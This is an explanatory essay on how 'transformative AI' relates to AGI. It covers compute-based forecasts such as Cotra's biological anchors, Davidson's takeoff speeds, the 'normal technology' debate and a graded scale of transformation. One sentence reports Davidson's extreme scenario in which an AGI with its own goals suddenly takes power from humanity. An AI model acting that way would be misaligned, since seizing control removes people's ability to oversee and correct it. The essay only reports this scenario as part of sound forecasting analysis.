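At that point, the services probably no longer count as narrow. Drexler wrote that "the 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI", where CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* defines AGI as a system "or a collection of AI systems" that can do virtually all human cognitive tasks, which would include Drexler's finished network. On that definition, Drexler's services would be transformative without being AGI only while they did enough work to change the economy but could not yet do virtually all of those tasks. They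 could remain transformative without ever becoming AGI only if AGI had to be a single system.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes how general AI might emerge from specialized agents without anyone intending it. Companies already combine such agents, for example by having one extract figures from documents for another to use, and standard communication protocols make this easier. The result could be a "patchwork AGI", a network with general abilities that no single agent in it has. How soon this happens depends partly on cost. If replacing human labor with agents remains expensive and awkward, the network will stay sparse and general abilities will arrive later.

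Some developers might prefer to keep the parts specialized. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) recommends coordinated groups of specialist systems as a more attainable and sustainable way to get the practical benefits people expect from AGI. But groups that delivered those benefits would be closer to AGI, because the benefits come largely from breadth.

Reliability is a better reason to expect narrow systems to last. In a July 2026 conference keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that for now an AI agent can't be general-purpose, work without supervision and handle high-stakes tasks all at once, though it can do any two of these. If he is right, AI that runs a power grid or a hospital ward unsupervised will have to be purpose-built for some time. Muehlhauser's example of AI in nuclear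 command and control would also stay narrow, since nobody would need those systems to do anything else. That example remains the clearest case of a transition without AGI, though the transition would be catastrophic.

A transition might not require better AI than exists today. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computing now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They expect this to turn at least the cognitive work that AI can already do into a cheap commodity, as machines did with much physical work, and call the process "cognitive industrialization".

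Their estimate shows how cheap some work could become, not how much the economy would change. As Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, the tasks that still needed people would become bottlenecks, which Jones calls weak links. The more of these tasks AI must take over for a transition to happen, the closer it has to come to being general. A broad economic transformation without AGI is therefore possible but probably unstable, whereas AI could remain narrow in a transformation driven by a single science or weapon.

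### The case for generality without transformation

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that AGI could arrive and change little, at least at first. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Weeks later, they applied the same reasoning to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (later renamed AI as Normal Technology). The argument has four main premises.

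Before a new AI capability has an economic impact, developers have to build products on it, people have to learn to use those products, and organizations have to rearrange themselves around them. Few people dispute this, but it alone doesn't show how quickly these steps happen.

**The last of these stages takes decades.** When electricity arrived, factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators and changing nothing else, which did not work well. The large gains came after they reorganized the factory floor around power that could go wherever they needed it, and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI as Normal Technology puts the delay at 40 years and predicts a similar process for AI. This premise is based on a few earlier technologies, none of which could help plan its own adoption.

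The main obstacles to transformative impact lie outside the AI. Clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, however good the drug's designer is. Laws prohibit some uses of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think society should refuse to let AI systems run large experiments on people, and a system under that restriction cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and argue that people decide how much power to give it.

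When AI speeds up part of a job, people move to the work that remains. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering before AI sped it up. Deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result still take as long as before. In translation, a more extreme example, AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

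Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from these premises that a company's announcement of AGI would not be "an actionable event" for businesses or governments. The premises support the claim that AGI need not bring *immediate* transformation, but they are weaker as an argument against eventual transformation, which the two have described differently over time. In May 2025 they considered it far from clear how AGI would raise economic growth to, say, 10% a year. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan called AI a transformative technology "on the scale of the industrial revolution" and said that economically transformative AI would definitely come, perhaps over a couple of decades.

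Karnofsky's definition doesn't specify how fast the change must happen, so AI is transformative on the 2026 version of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though slowly. Genewein and colleagues miss this when they describe a "normal" AGI as having effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long period of AGI without a transition, followed by the transition itself. AGI could exist permanently without a transition only if something kept blocking its effects, such as a lasting ban, a prohibitive cost or weak links that AI never overcomes.

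### Replies from those who expect a faster change

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor had focused on the wrong adopters. The pair had cited hospitals and courts, where officials deliberate at length before approving each tool. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues argue that the most aggressive users determine how quickly AI is adopted. They reason that individuals can use a general AI without waiting for their institutions because it converses like a person and fits easily into existing work. A lawyer, for example, can consult it like a paralegal. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

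In a guide to their essay, published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that access to a tool is different from real change in how people work. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day.

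The two surveys are weak evidence about how fast people would adopt AGI, because 76% and 12% are so far apart that the surveys probably measured different things, and AI has improved a great deal since both. Alexander's group is right that individuals can take up AI quickly, but the electric factory example is about reorganization, which a count of users does not measure.

The second part of the group's reply matters more. In its scenario, the most important adopters are the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and know how to use the technology. They could use AI to build better AI, and repeat the process until it far surpassed people. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark similarly wrote in *Import AI 458* in May 2026 that AI might soon be able to develop its own successor, which would "utterly transform the economy and the broader world" (Clark, 2026).

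Narayanan takes the first half of this prediction seriously and rejects the second. He treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate dimensions of progress, none of which implies another. Self-improvement could mean anything from automatically searching for small tweaks to replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who work on AI worldwide. He expects it to help most where a computer can check the result, as with a model's speed, and to do much less for creativity. Even great success in the laboratory would not speed up clinical trials. In the guide, he and Kapoor concede that if AI does achieve self-improvement, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong.

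Alexander's group thinks a superintelligence could get around many outside obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. It also doubts that the obstacles are as fixed as they look. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how fast companies could expand each round of testing. The group answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the delay to AI needing far more experience than a person to learn the same thing, and suggests that better AI might need less. This is a fair point about learning, but it does not apply to drug trials, which have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. A transition could still begin in industries that have no such wait.

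Another critic, oliviahelens, grants in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor's slow timetable is probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035, but thinks it more important to ask whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Such a change would count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition, however long it took.

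In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that shows how much of their dispute depends on the meaning of AGI. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both camps agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal at all.

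Narayanan and Kapoor could agree to this because they do not believe that strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory. They think it would have to learn from long use in the real world, and the world would adapt along the way. They say a weaker kind of AGI could arrive without much effect. Such a system would outperform people on a wide range of tests but still fail at many ordinary jobs. Wide use of AGI without a transition is harder to imagine under stronger definitions of AGI.

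### Capability speed and impact speed

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, studied how quickly AI might go from doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work to doing all of it. In the full version of the study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, he distinguishes two speeds that earlier debates had often conflated. Capabilities takeoff speed is how fast AI improves as it approaches and passes human ability. Impact takeoff speed is how fast AI's effects grow from significant to transformative, in Karnofsky's sense. One of his measures of impact takeoff speed is the time it takes world economic growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year.

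Fast progress in capabilities makes fast impact more likely, but Davidson describes how either could happen faster than the other. AI might improve very quickly while regulation and safety concerns kept it out of the economy, and if those barriers came down over many decades, the impact would be slow. Or delays in adoption might shrink as AI improved, so that its impact grew faster than its capabilities. In his extreme case, regulation prevents nearly all economic impact until an AGI with its own goals suddenly takes power from humanity.

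His numbers mostly concern capabilities. He measured progress in effective compute, the amount of computing used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, his median guess is that AI able to do all the tasks needs about 3,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. With effective compute growing about 20-fold a year, closing that gap would take roughly three years. Under his more extreme assumptions, it would take half a year or 16 years. The slides list one limitation of the model as its assumption that there is no delay between developing and deploying AI.

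The report's definition of ability also includes part of adoption. Davidson counts a task only if AI can "readily" perform it, meaning that organizations would find the necessary changes profitable and could finish them within a year if they made this a priority. The factories in Narayanan's example took 40 years, so a reader who combined Davidson's three years with Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of AGI would expect a transition much too soon.

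Even AGI in Davidson's sense could run into physical limits. In his growth model, an unlimited supply of AI workers raises output only about fourfold if equipment and technology stay fixed, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house. Further growth requires more equipment or better technology. Davidson thinks impact speed is probably the more important of the two, but finds it harder to forecast because it depends on more things.

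### How strongly AGI predicts transformation

AGI and transformative AI are logically independent, but they may still tend to occur together. They share causes, such as more computing power and better algorithms. Each could also help bring about the other, since AGI could do much of the work needed for a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, and narrow AI that sped up science would probably also speed up AI research.

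The four cells give an exact way to compare the two probabilities. For any given date,

P(transformative AI) − P(AGI) = P(transformation without AGI) − P(AGI without transformation).

The probability of each milestone includes the case where both happen by a given date, so which one is more likely depends only on whether AGI without a transition is more probable than a transition without AGI. For illustration, if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by some year, and a transition has a 40% chance of happening by then with AGI and a 5% chance without it, then AGI makes a transition eight times as likely. Despite this strong dependence, the overall probability of transformative AI is only 22.5%, less than half that of AGI, because AGI without a transition has a 30% chance and a transition without AGI has only a 2.5% chance.

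Karnofsky expected transformative AI to be easier to reach than AGI because there were more ways to reach it. That holds if AI counts as transformative once its effects are more or less locked in, as Muehlhauser proposed, or if adoption is quick. If the transition has to be visible and takes decades, AGI could well come first.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns this delay. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI, and the management scholar Ethan Mollick called it "jagged" AGI, meaning excellent at some things and poor at others. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that such claims have become more common without any agreement on what the term means. Narayanan himself said in 2026 that AGI was already here in one sense, because existing models could transform the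 economy once people dealt with the obstacles to using them. If these claims are right, AGI in a weak sense arrived without an immediate transition.

His team's measurements suggest one reason for the delay. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent that is right 70% of the time always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can safely give it those tasks. If it instead fails unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, someone has to check everything it does. In May 2026, Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI could not yet perform any job from 2022 end to end.

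AI capabilities have advanced faster than either camp expected. The joint statement of November 2025 predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. By mid-2026, Genewein and colleagues could list AI-generated results, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow. These results weaken Narayanan's argument that a lack of creativity will hold AI back, but not his point about clinical trials.

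Narayanan and Kapoor's framework predicts progress in capabilities and slow change in jobs. But the AI Futures Project also expected AI to be fairly normal before strong AGI, so the absence of a transition so far is little help in deciding between the two views. A better test would be AI that was as reliable and adaptable as a good employee but still changed little after years of unrestricted use, which nobody has observed. Karnofsky's "likely" therefore remains reasonable for AGI in the demanding sense he used, if people are free to use it and the forecast allows enough time for that use. It is too strong for systems that merely pass most tests of human ability.

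AGI may also be a poor marker of when the transition happens. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if AI keeps accelerating, society could go through a series of transformations as AI opens up one field of science and technology after another. Some of these could come before anyone agrees that AGI exists, and the largest might come well after.

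## The transformative model as a stand-in in compute-based forecasts

There is no unit for how much AI transforms the world, so nobody can extend a trend line for it. Cotra instead based her forecast of when transformative AI will arrive on the computation used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer), because the amount a developer can afford has followed fairly steady trends.

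Compute-based forecasts depend on how much computation it takes to train a program, and a transition has no such figure. In her 2020 report, Cotra therefore replaced "AI that transforms the world" with a *transformative model*, a single trained model that would have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution if people ran many copies of it. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report, Cotra asked in what year an AI project could first obtain enough computation to train such a model.

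A more familiar method is to list what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today, and extrapolate. Cotra told Filan that people disagree too much about how to measure that progress. Some had argued to her that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs, so the rest would take 1,000 years. Others thought AI had already solved vision, movement, hearing and language, so combining them would take only a couple of years.

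In the 1990s, futurists such as Ray Kurzweil had already based AGI forecasts on computing power. They expected AGI once a computer as powerful as the brain cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000, and their dates mostly fell between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out the large expense of training, which is how developers search for the program such a computer would need.

### Dropping the model into today's world

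A model meets Cotra's growth threshold for being transformative if introducing it into the world of 2021, her present day, would make the economy double within a couple of years and keep accelerating.

The test refers to today's world because weaker AI will probably change the economy before a transformative model exists. Suppose earlier systems have already raised growth from 3% to 15% a year, and the new model raises it to 30%. The new model has only doubled the growth rate, though it might have raised it tenfold in the economy of 2021. Fixing the starting point avoids this problem, but it also makes the test impossible to carry out, because the economy of 2021 will no longer exist by the time anyone has the model.

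To illustrate what would count as a transformative model, Cotra pictured a virtual human who could do any remote job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. She considered this sufficient but slightly more than necessary, since a transformative model could have gaps in some abilities and make up for them by being superhuman in others.

The forecast gives the year in which someone could afford to train the model, but the transition could come later. Firms need time to adopt a new technology, and governments may restrict it. Developers need data and suitable practice tasks as well as chips. Training might also be slow. Filan pointed out that a computer performing 10^20 operations a second would take about 300 years to perform 10^30 operations. Cotra replied that developers can do much of the work in parallel, for example by processing 100 million examples in 1,000 steps of 100,000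 each. She was less sure that this would work for the most expensive kinds of training.

Other omitted factors could make the transition come sooner. Many specialized systems might together transform the economy before anyone could afford one general model. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky added that weaker AI could earn money for its developers and help researchers make computing cheaper, which would allow the final training run to happen sooner.

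Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so Epoch AI suggests treating Cotra's date as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of transformative AI. That is reasonable if "arrival" means AI with the necessary abilities exists. But the date doesn't limit how late the transition could come, since a lasting ban could postpone it indefinitely.

### From a brain to a training run

The calculation starts with the human brain, which shows that a physical system can have the abilities Cotra had in mind. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would match the brain's. A synapse, the connection between two neurons, fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to roughly 1 to 10 operations. Synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so computation inside neurons adds little to the total unless each neuron does more than a thousand times as much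 as each synapse. This gives a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The usual objection is that this simple count must leave out some of what the brain does.

Cotra then adjusted for the differences between a brain and a transformative model. The model could be less general than a person, so it might need only a tenth of the brain's computing power. But engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and record less detail. Cotra allowed a factor of about 100 for this, so she estimated that the model would need ten times the brain's computing power, or 10^16 FLOP per second.

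The cost of training a model of that size depends on how much practice it needs:

*training computation = computation per second × seconds per attempt × number of attempts*

The number of attempts rises with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Cotra calls the length of an attempt the effective horizon length. This is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well, measured in subjective seconds (a subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second). A language model gets feedback after predicting a single word. A model that plays the video game StarCraft may get feedback only after ten minutes, when the game is won or lost, and one that works on a hard mathematics problem may get it only after an hour.

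Nobody knew how long the attempts would have to be for a transformative model, so Cotra considered everything from one second to about 32 years. She split this range into three "anchors", or starting points for the estimate, and added three more based on biology. Epoch AI gives these medians and weights:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
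| Lifetime | What a brain computes between birth and age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Attempts lasting from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Attempts lasting from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Attempts lasting from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
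| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors do not use the formula. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years. Cotra raised the lifetime median to 10^28, partly because machines learn less efficiently than children. For evolution, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm.

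Cotra's weights on the anchors are her own judgments, and most of the criticism she received was about them. Weighting the anchors equally hardly moved the median, but the weights matter more for the next five or ten years. She gave less weight to cheap routes because she thought someone would already have taken them. She reasoned that a transformative model that cost only $1 million to train would almost certainly exist already, but she did not draw that conclusion for one that cost $30 billion. People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected that this ruled out their view in advance, and she agreed that it partly did.

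### When someone could pay for it

In 2021 Karnofsky put the cost of training a model of this size on the hardest tasks at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected three trends to make such training affordable. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two or three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. Spending on the largest training run would start at about $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years or so, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

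Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020. If the price halves 12 times by 2050, a dollar will buy about 4,000 times as much, and a trillion dollars will buy about 4 × 10^32 operations. If algorithms also become 4,000 times as efficient, those operations will do as much as about 10^36 would have done in 2020. That is enough for the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, which together have 60% of the weight, but not for the long-horizon and evolution medians.

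Cotra's full model spreads each anchor over a wide range and limits how far algorithms can improve. It gives transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year is 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Cotra told Filan that the probability of transformative AI within five years would rise from 3% to 10% if developers were already willing to spend $100 billion on a training run instead of $1 billion.

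### The anchors and the training runs of 2026

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares Cotra's assumptions with later estimates. According to those estimates, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together these make effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold implied by Cotra's assumptions.

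Developers often keep the size of their training runs secret, but these growth rates allow an estimate for 2026. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and six years of 3.6-fold annual growth gives about 2 × 10^26. The same growth rate applied to Google's PaLM, which took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, gives about 4 × 10^26. Because Cotra's anchors are based on 2020 algorithms, a fair comparison must also count six years of algorithmic improvement, which raises the estimate based on GPT-3 to about 1.5 × 10^29.

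On this estimate, the largest training runs of 2026 are already about 15 times the lifetime median. They would need to grow roughly 700-fold to reach the short-horizon median, 200,000-fold to reach the medium-horizon median and nearly a trillionfold to reach the evolution median. If effective computation kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs would pass the short-horizon median around 2029, the medium-horizon median around 2031 and the long-horizon median around 2034. The later dates are doubtful because spending cannot grow that fast for long.

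World growth has not jumped tenfold, which is weak evidence against the lifetime anchor. It is weak because slow adoption could also explain the lack of a jump, and because the test is what a model would do if people used it everywhere.

Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a leading 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed that progress on a transformative model would be slower, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test, and used a rate of about 30% a year. Over six years, that rate makes algorithms about five times as efficient, while threefold annual progress makes them about 730 times as efficient. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers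 have already found most of the savings.

In 2025 John Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's extension of Cotra's model, and its median moved from 2043 to 2030. The method has therefore held up better than its original date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic, had expected a change of approach to make the calculation irrelevant, but no such change had occurred by the time of the retrospective. The new date's agreement with current opinion doesn't confirm the anchors, though, since that opinion could also be wrong.

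### Whether the definition affects the calculation

Cotra could have corrected her largest error without reconsidering what transformative AI is. In a footnote, Epoch AI suspects that she would have used the same anchors even if she had defined transformative AI somewhat differently.

The inputs support that suspicion. The brain's computing power, the length of an attempt and the price of chips do not depend on how fast the world economy grows. If Cotra had required growth to become five times faster instead of ten, she would not obviously have had to change any number in the calculation.

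Other writers have used the same calculation to forecast different targets. Karnofsky uses it to forecast PASTA, and reports a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten treats it as a forecast of AGI. These targets can be reached decades apart if adoption is slow, but the calculation includes nothing that could distinguish them.

The definition affects one input, how powerful the model must be. Cotra allowed it to be a tenth as powerful as she would otherwise have required, because transforming the economy might not require everything a person can do. A smaller model also needs fewer attempts during training, so this reduces the computation needed for training roughly 100-fold for the three horizon anchors. On the trends she assumed after 2025, affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 2.5-fold a year. Requiring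 full human ability would therefore have delayed the dates from those anchors by about five years. She chose the factor of ten by judgment and did not derive it from a growth rate.

The definition has a larger role before the calculation begins, as the reason for using a human brain instead of a mouse brain. Cotra believed that virtual workers with roughly human abilities would make the economy grow ten times faster, which is an economic claim. If Jones is right about weak links, Cotra could have the correct date for virtual workers and still be decades early about the transition. Her forecast is best understood as a forecast of an ability, combined with a separate assumption that the ability would be enough to cause the transition.

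### The lower bar of 2022

Cotra originally imagined the transformative model as one that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. In 2022 she revised this view. She now thought it would probably be enough for AI to automate most of the work of developing AI, and so speed up progress in the field manyfold.

She explained the change with an example. Suppose human researchers need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist. If they have AI developers that make the field ten times as productive, they need only one year. The AI scientist then speeds up the rest of technology as before, so the world changes almost as soon as AI research is automated.

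Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. AI research also seemed well suited to training on short attempts, partly because there is so much code to learn from. Cotra had expected training to need long attempts mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. She decided that the first such models might not need this ability if they could make AI research much faster without it.

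Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and her median moved from about 2050 to about 2040. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, with the new bar first. Another was her finding that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much useful computation as she had assumed.

The revision shows that a forecast can change a lot while the definition stays the same. Cotra still meant AI with the impact of an industrial revolution, but she now estimated the compute needed to train a less capable system that would lead to it through more steps. The system would speed up AI research, better AI would speed up science, and science would transform the economy. Any of these steps could be slower than she expected. For example, automated researchers would still need chips to run their experiments, and replacing human researchers does not supply more chips.

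The dates from 2020 and 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. Cotra has since moved to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and has forecast more specific milestones. She told 80,000 Hours that by the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every task they can do remotely from a computer. In Asterisk, she said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years.

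Her shorter-range forecasts have also proved too slow. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year, AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. A model released in February already managed tasks of about 12 hours, although with wide error margins. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours and put the chance that AI research would be fully automated by then at about 10%.

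Other forecasters have chosen the same kind of target. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) estimates when AI will do nearly all the work of AI research and development, but not how this will affect the world. The predicted date depends most on how quickly automation proceeds and how fast the returns to better software diminish.

By November 2026, the acceleration that Cotra had considered in 2022 was partly measurable. METR investigated the AI company Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers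 deliberately slowed down.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is a doubling of the earlier pace because of AI. She wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A doubling at one company is still well short of the manyfold speed-up she thought in 2022 would be enough to transform the world.

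## Graded versions and looser uses of the term

If AI changed the world only as much as electricity did, it would not be transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) argued that policymakers were neglecting this intermediate level of change. They also found that writers used "transformative" for anything from effects AI was already having to an unprecedented break in human history. To separate these uses, they replaced the single threshold with a scale.

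### Three levels of transformation

Every level requires practically irreversible change, which society would find extremely difficult to undo. The levels differ in breadth (how many areas of life the change affects) and extremity (how large the change is for the time it takes). The first version of the scheme had only two levels, but also a third dimension for how deeply a change affects the basic ways people live and work. The final version, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone published in the journal *Futures* in 2022, has three levels.

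| Level | Breadth | Extremity | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly one domain, such as warfare | Can be low or high | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI (the middle level) | Most important aspects of life and society | Large, but with precedents | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society | Large enough to bend long-run measures of human well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

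The middle level corresponds to what economists call a general-purpose technology. Such a technology has uses throughout the economy, has a lot of room to improve, and leads to inventions that depend on it, as electricity led to lightbulbs and telephones. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) notes that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described these technologies in 1995 as engines of growth whose impact depends on further innovation in the industries that adopt them.

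Comparing nuclear weapons with electricity shows why breadth matters. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 changed the calculations of the great powers suddenly and permanently, since nobody can unlearn how to build such a weapon. But it did little to change how most people worked, traveled or ran their homes. Electricity changed all of these, though over decades. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) used a similar contrast to describe AI as an "enabler", closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. That description fits AI as a whole, but a single application can still resemble a weapon, and the narrow level covers such cases.

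The names of the levels can cause confusion, because Open Philanthropy's transformative AI corresponds to *radically* transformative AI on the scale. In a later version of their paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it plausible that transformative AI would arise over the next decade, possibly through larger language models. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arising within 20 years. The first forecast is about a change comparable to electricity and the second about one comparable to the industrial revolution, so they don't necessarily disagree about timing. Quoting the first without its definition greatly overstates the predicted impact.

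Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone could have avoided the clash by inventing a name for the middle level and keeping Karnofsky's term for the top one. Their own name for the top level has had some use. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about competition between governments and AI companies, the players race to develop radically transformative AI. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI, also includes Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's paper among its core readings. But Open Philanthropy kept its own usage, so both senses of "transformative AI" are still in use.

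### Problems with the scale

Irreversibility is a weak requirement by itself. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the QWERTY keyboard as an example of lock-in. It was patented in 1878 and is practically impossible to replace, although many people think a different arrangement of keys would be better. The keyboard is clearly not transformative, so the definition depends mainly on the condition that the change must affect something important. Irreversibility also depends on what tools people have. They suggest that radically transformative AI might undo inequalities left by colonialism, which had seemed practically permanent. By the same reasoning, more powerful AI might later undo a change that an earlier system had seemed to make permanent.

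Broader changes are often more extreme, but not always. Nuclear weapons changed one domain drastically within a few years, while standard time zones changed daily life almost everywhere, but only slightly. The scale has no good place for either combination. It puts nuclear weapons on the same level as a technology that permanently but modestly changed schools, and both below electricity. A government deciding what to prepare for might reasonably rank them differently, since an extreme change in warfare can kill more people than a broad change in the economy. Stating a change's breadth and extremity is more informative than stating its level, and makes the level unnecessary.

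A more serious difficulty comes from the word "potential". In the first version of the scheme, a system had to lead to change of the required size. The later definition, which Convergence Analysis quotes, requires only the "potential to lead to" it. This lets policymakers classify a system before it has had those effects. But almost any powerful technology has some potential for enormous change, and the definition sets no minimum probability.

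A large nuclear war could end industrial civilization, so nuclear weapons would belong on the top level if ranked by their potential. They are on the narrow level only because no such war has happened. The scale therefore ranks its historical examples by their actual effects but AI by its potential effects. Specifying the conditions can make the comparison fairer. Epoch AI, for example, defined transformative AI as AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". Applying this definition still requires predicting the effects of wide deployment.

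### Whether one technology can reach the top level

The historical examples for the top level are clusters of technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rely on Robert Ayres, who divided the period since 1770 into five technological transformations. The industrial revolution covers the first two, from 1770 to 1800 and from 1825 to 1850, which involved coal, steam power, factories and railroads. If it took a cluster of technologies to produce the industrial revolution, it is doubtful whether AI alone could produce another.

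The economist Carlota Perez (2024) makes a related distinction in *AI is part of larger technological revolution*. She accepts that AI will probably transform or eliminate many industries, but argues that a revolutionary technology is not the same as a technological revolution, and that AI belongs to a larger revolution that is still spreading. On that account, AI would be on the middle level, and the whole cluster of technologies in that revolution would produce any change on the top level.

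Ben Garfinkel's 2022 history of general-purpose technologies, as summarized by Convergence Analysis, comes closer to naming single-technology precedents. He classes domesticated crops and the steam engine as "revolutionary technologies", general-purpose technologies that support an especially fundamental change in how an economy produces things. But he says only that they helped trigger the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The lack of a single-technology precedent matters most if AI is required to cause the whole transition by itself. It matters less under Karnofsky's wording, since a technology can precipitate a transition that also depends on others. "AI" also refers to many technologies, so it may be fairer to compare it with steam, coal and factories together than with the steam engine alone.

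Electricity and computers hardly sped up growth in the richest countries, which suggests a large gap between the middle and top levels. But The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that trend growth in income per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even during the industrial revolution. This is therefore a stronger objection to forecasts of tenfold growth than to the idea that AI could reach the top level without such growth.

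### Whether the lower levels come first

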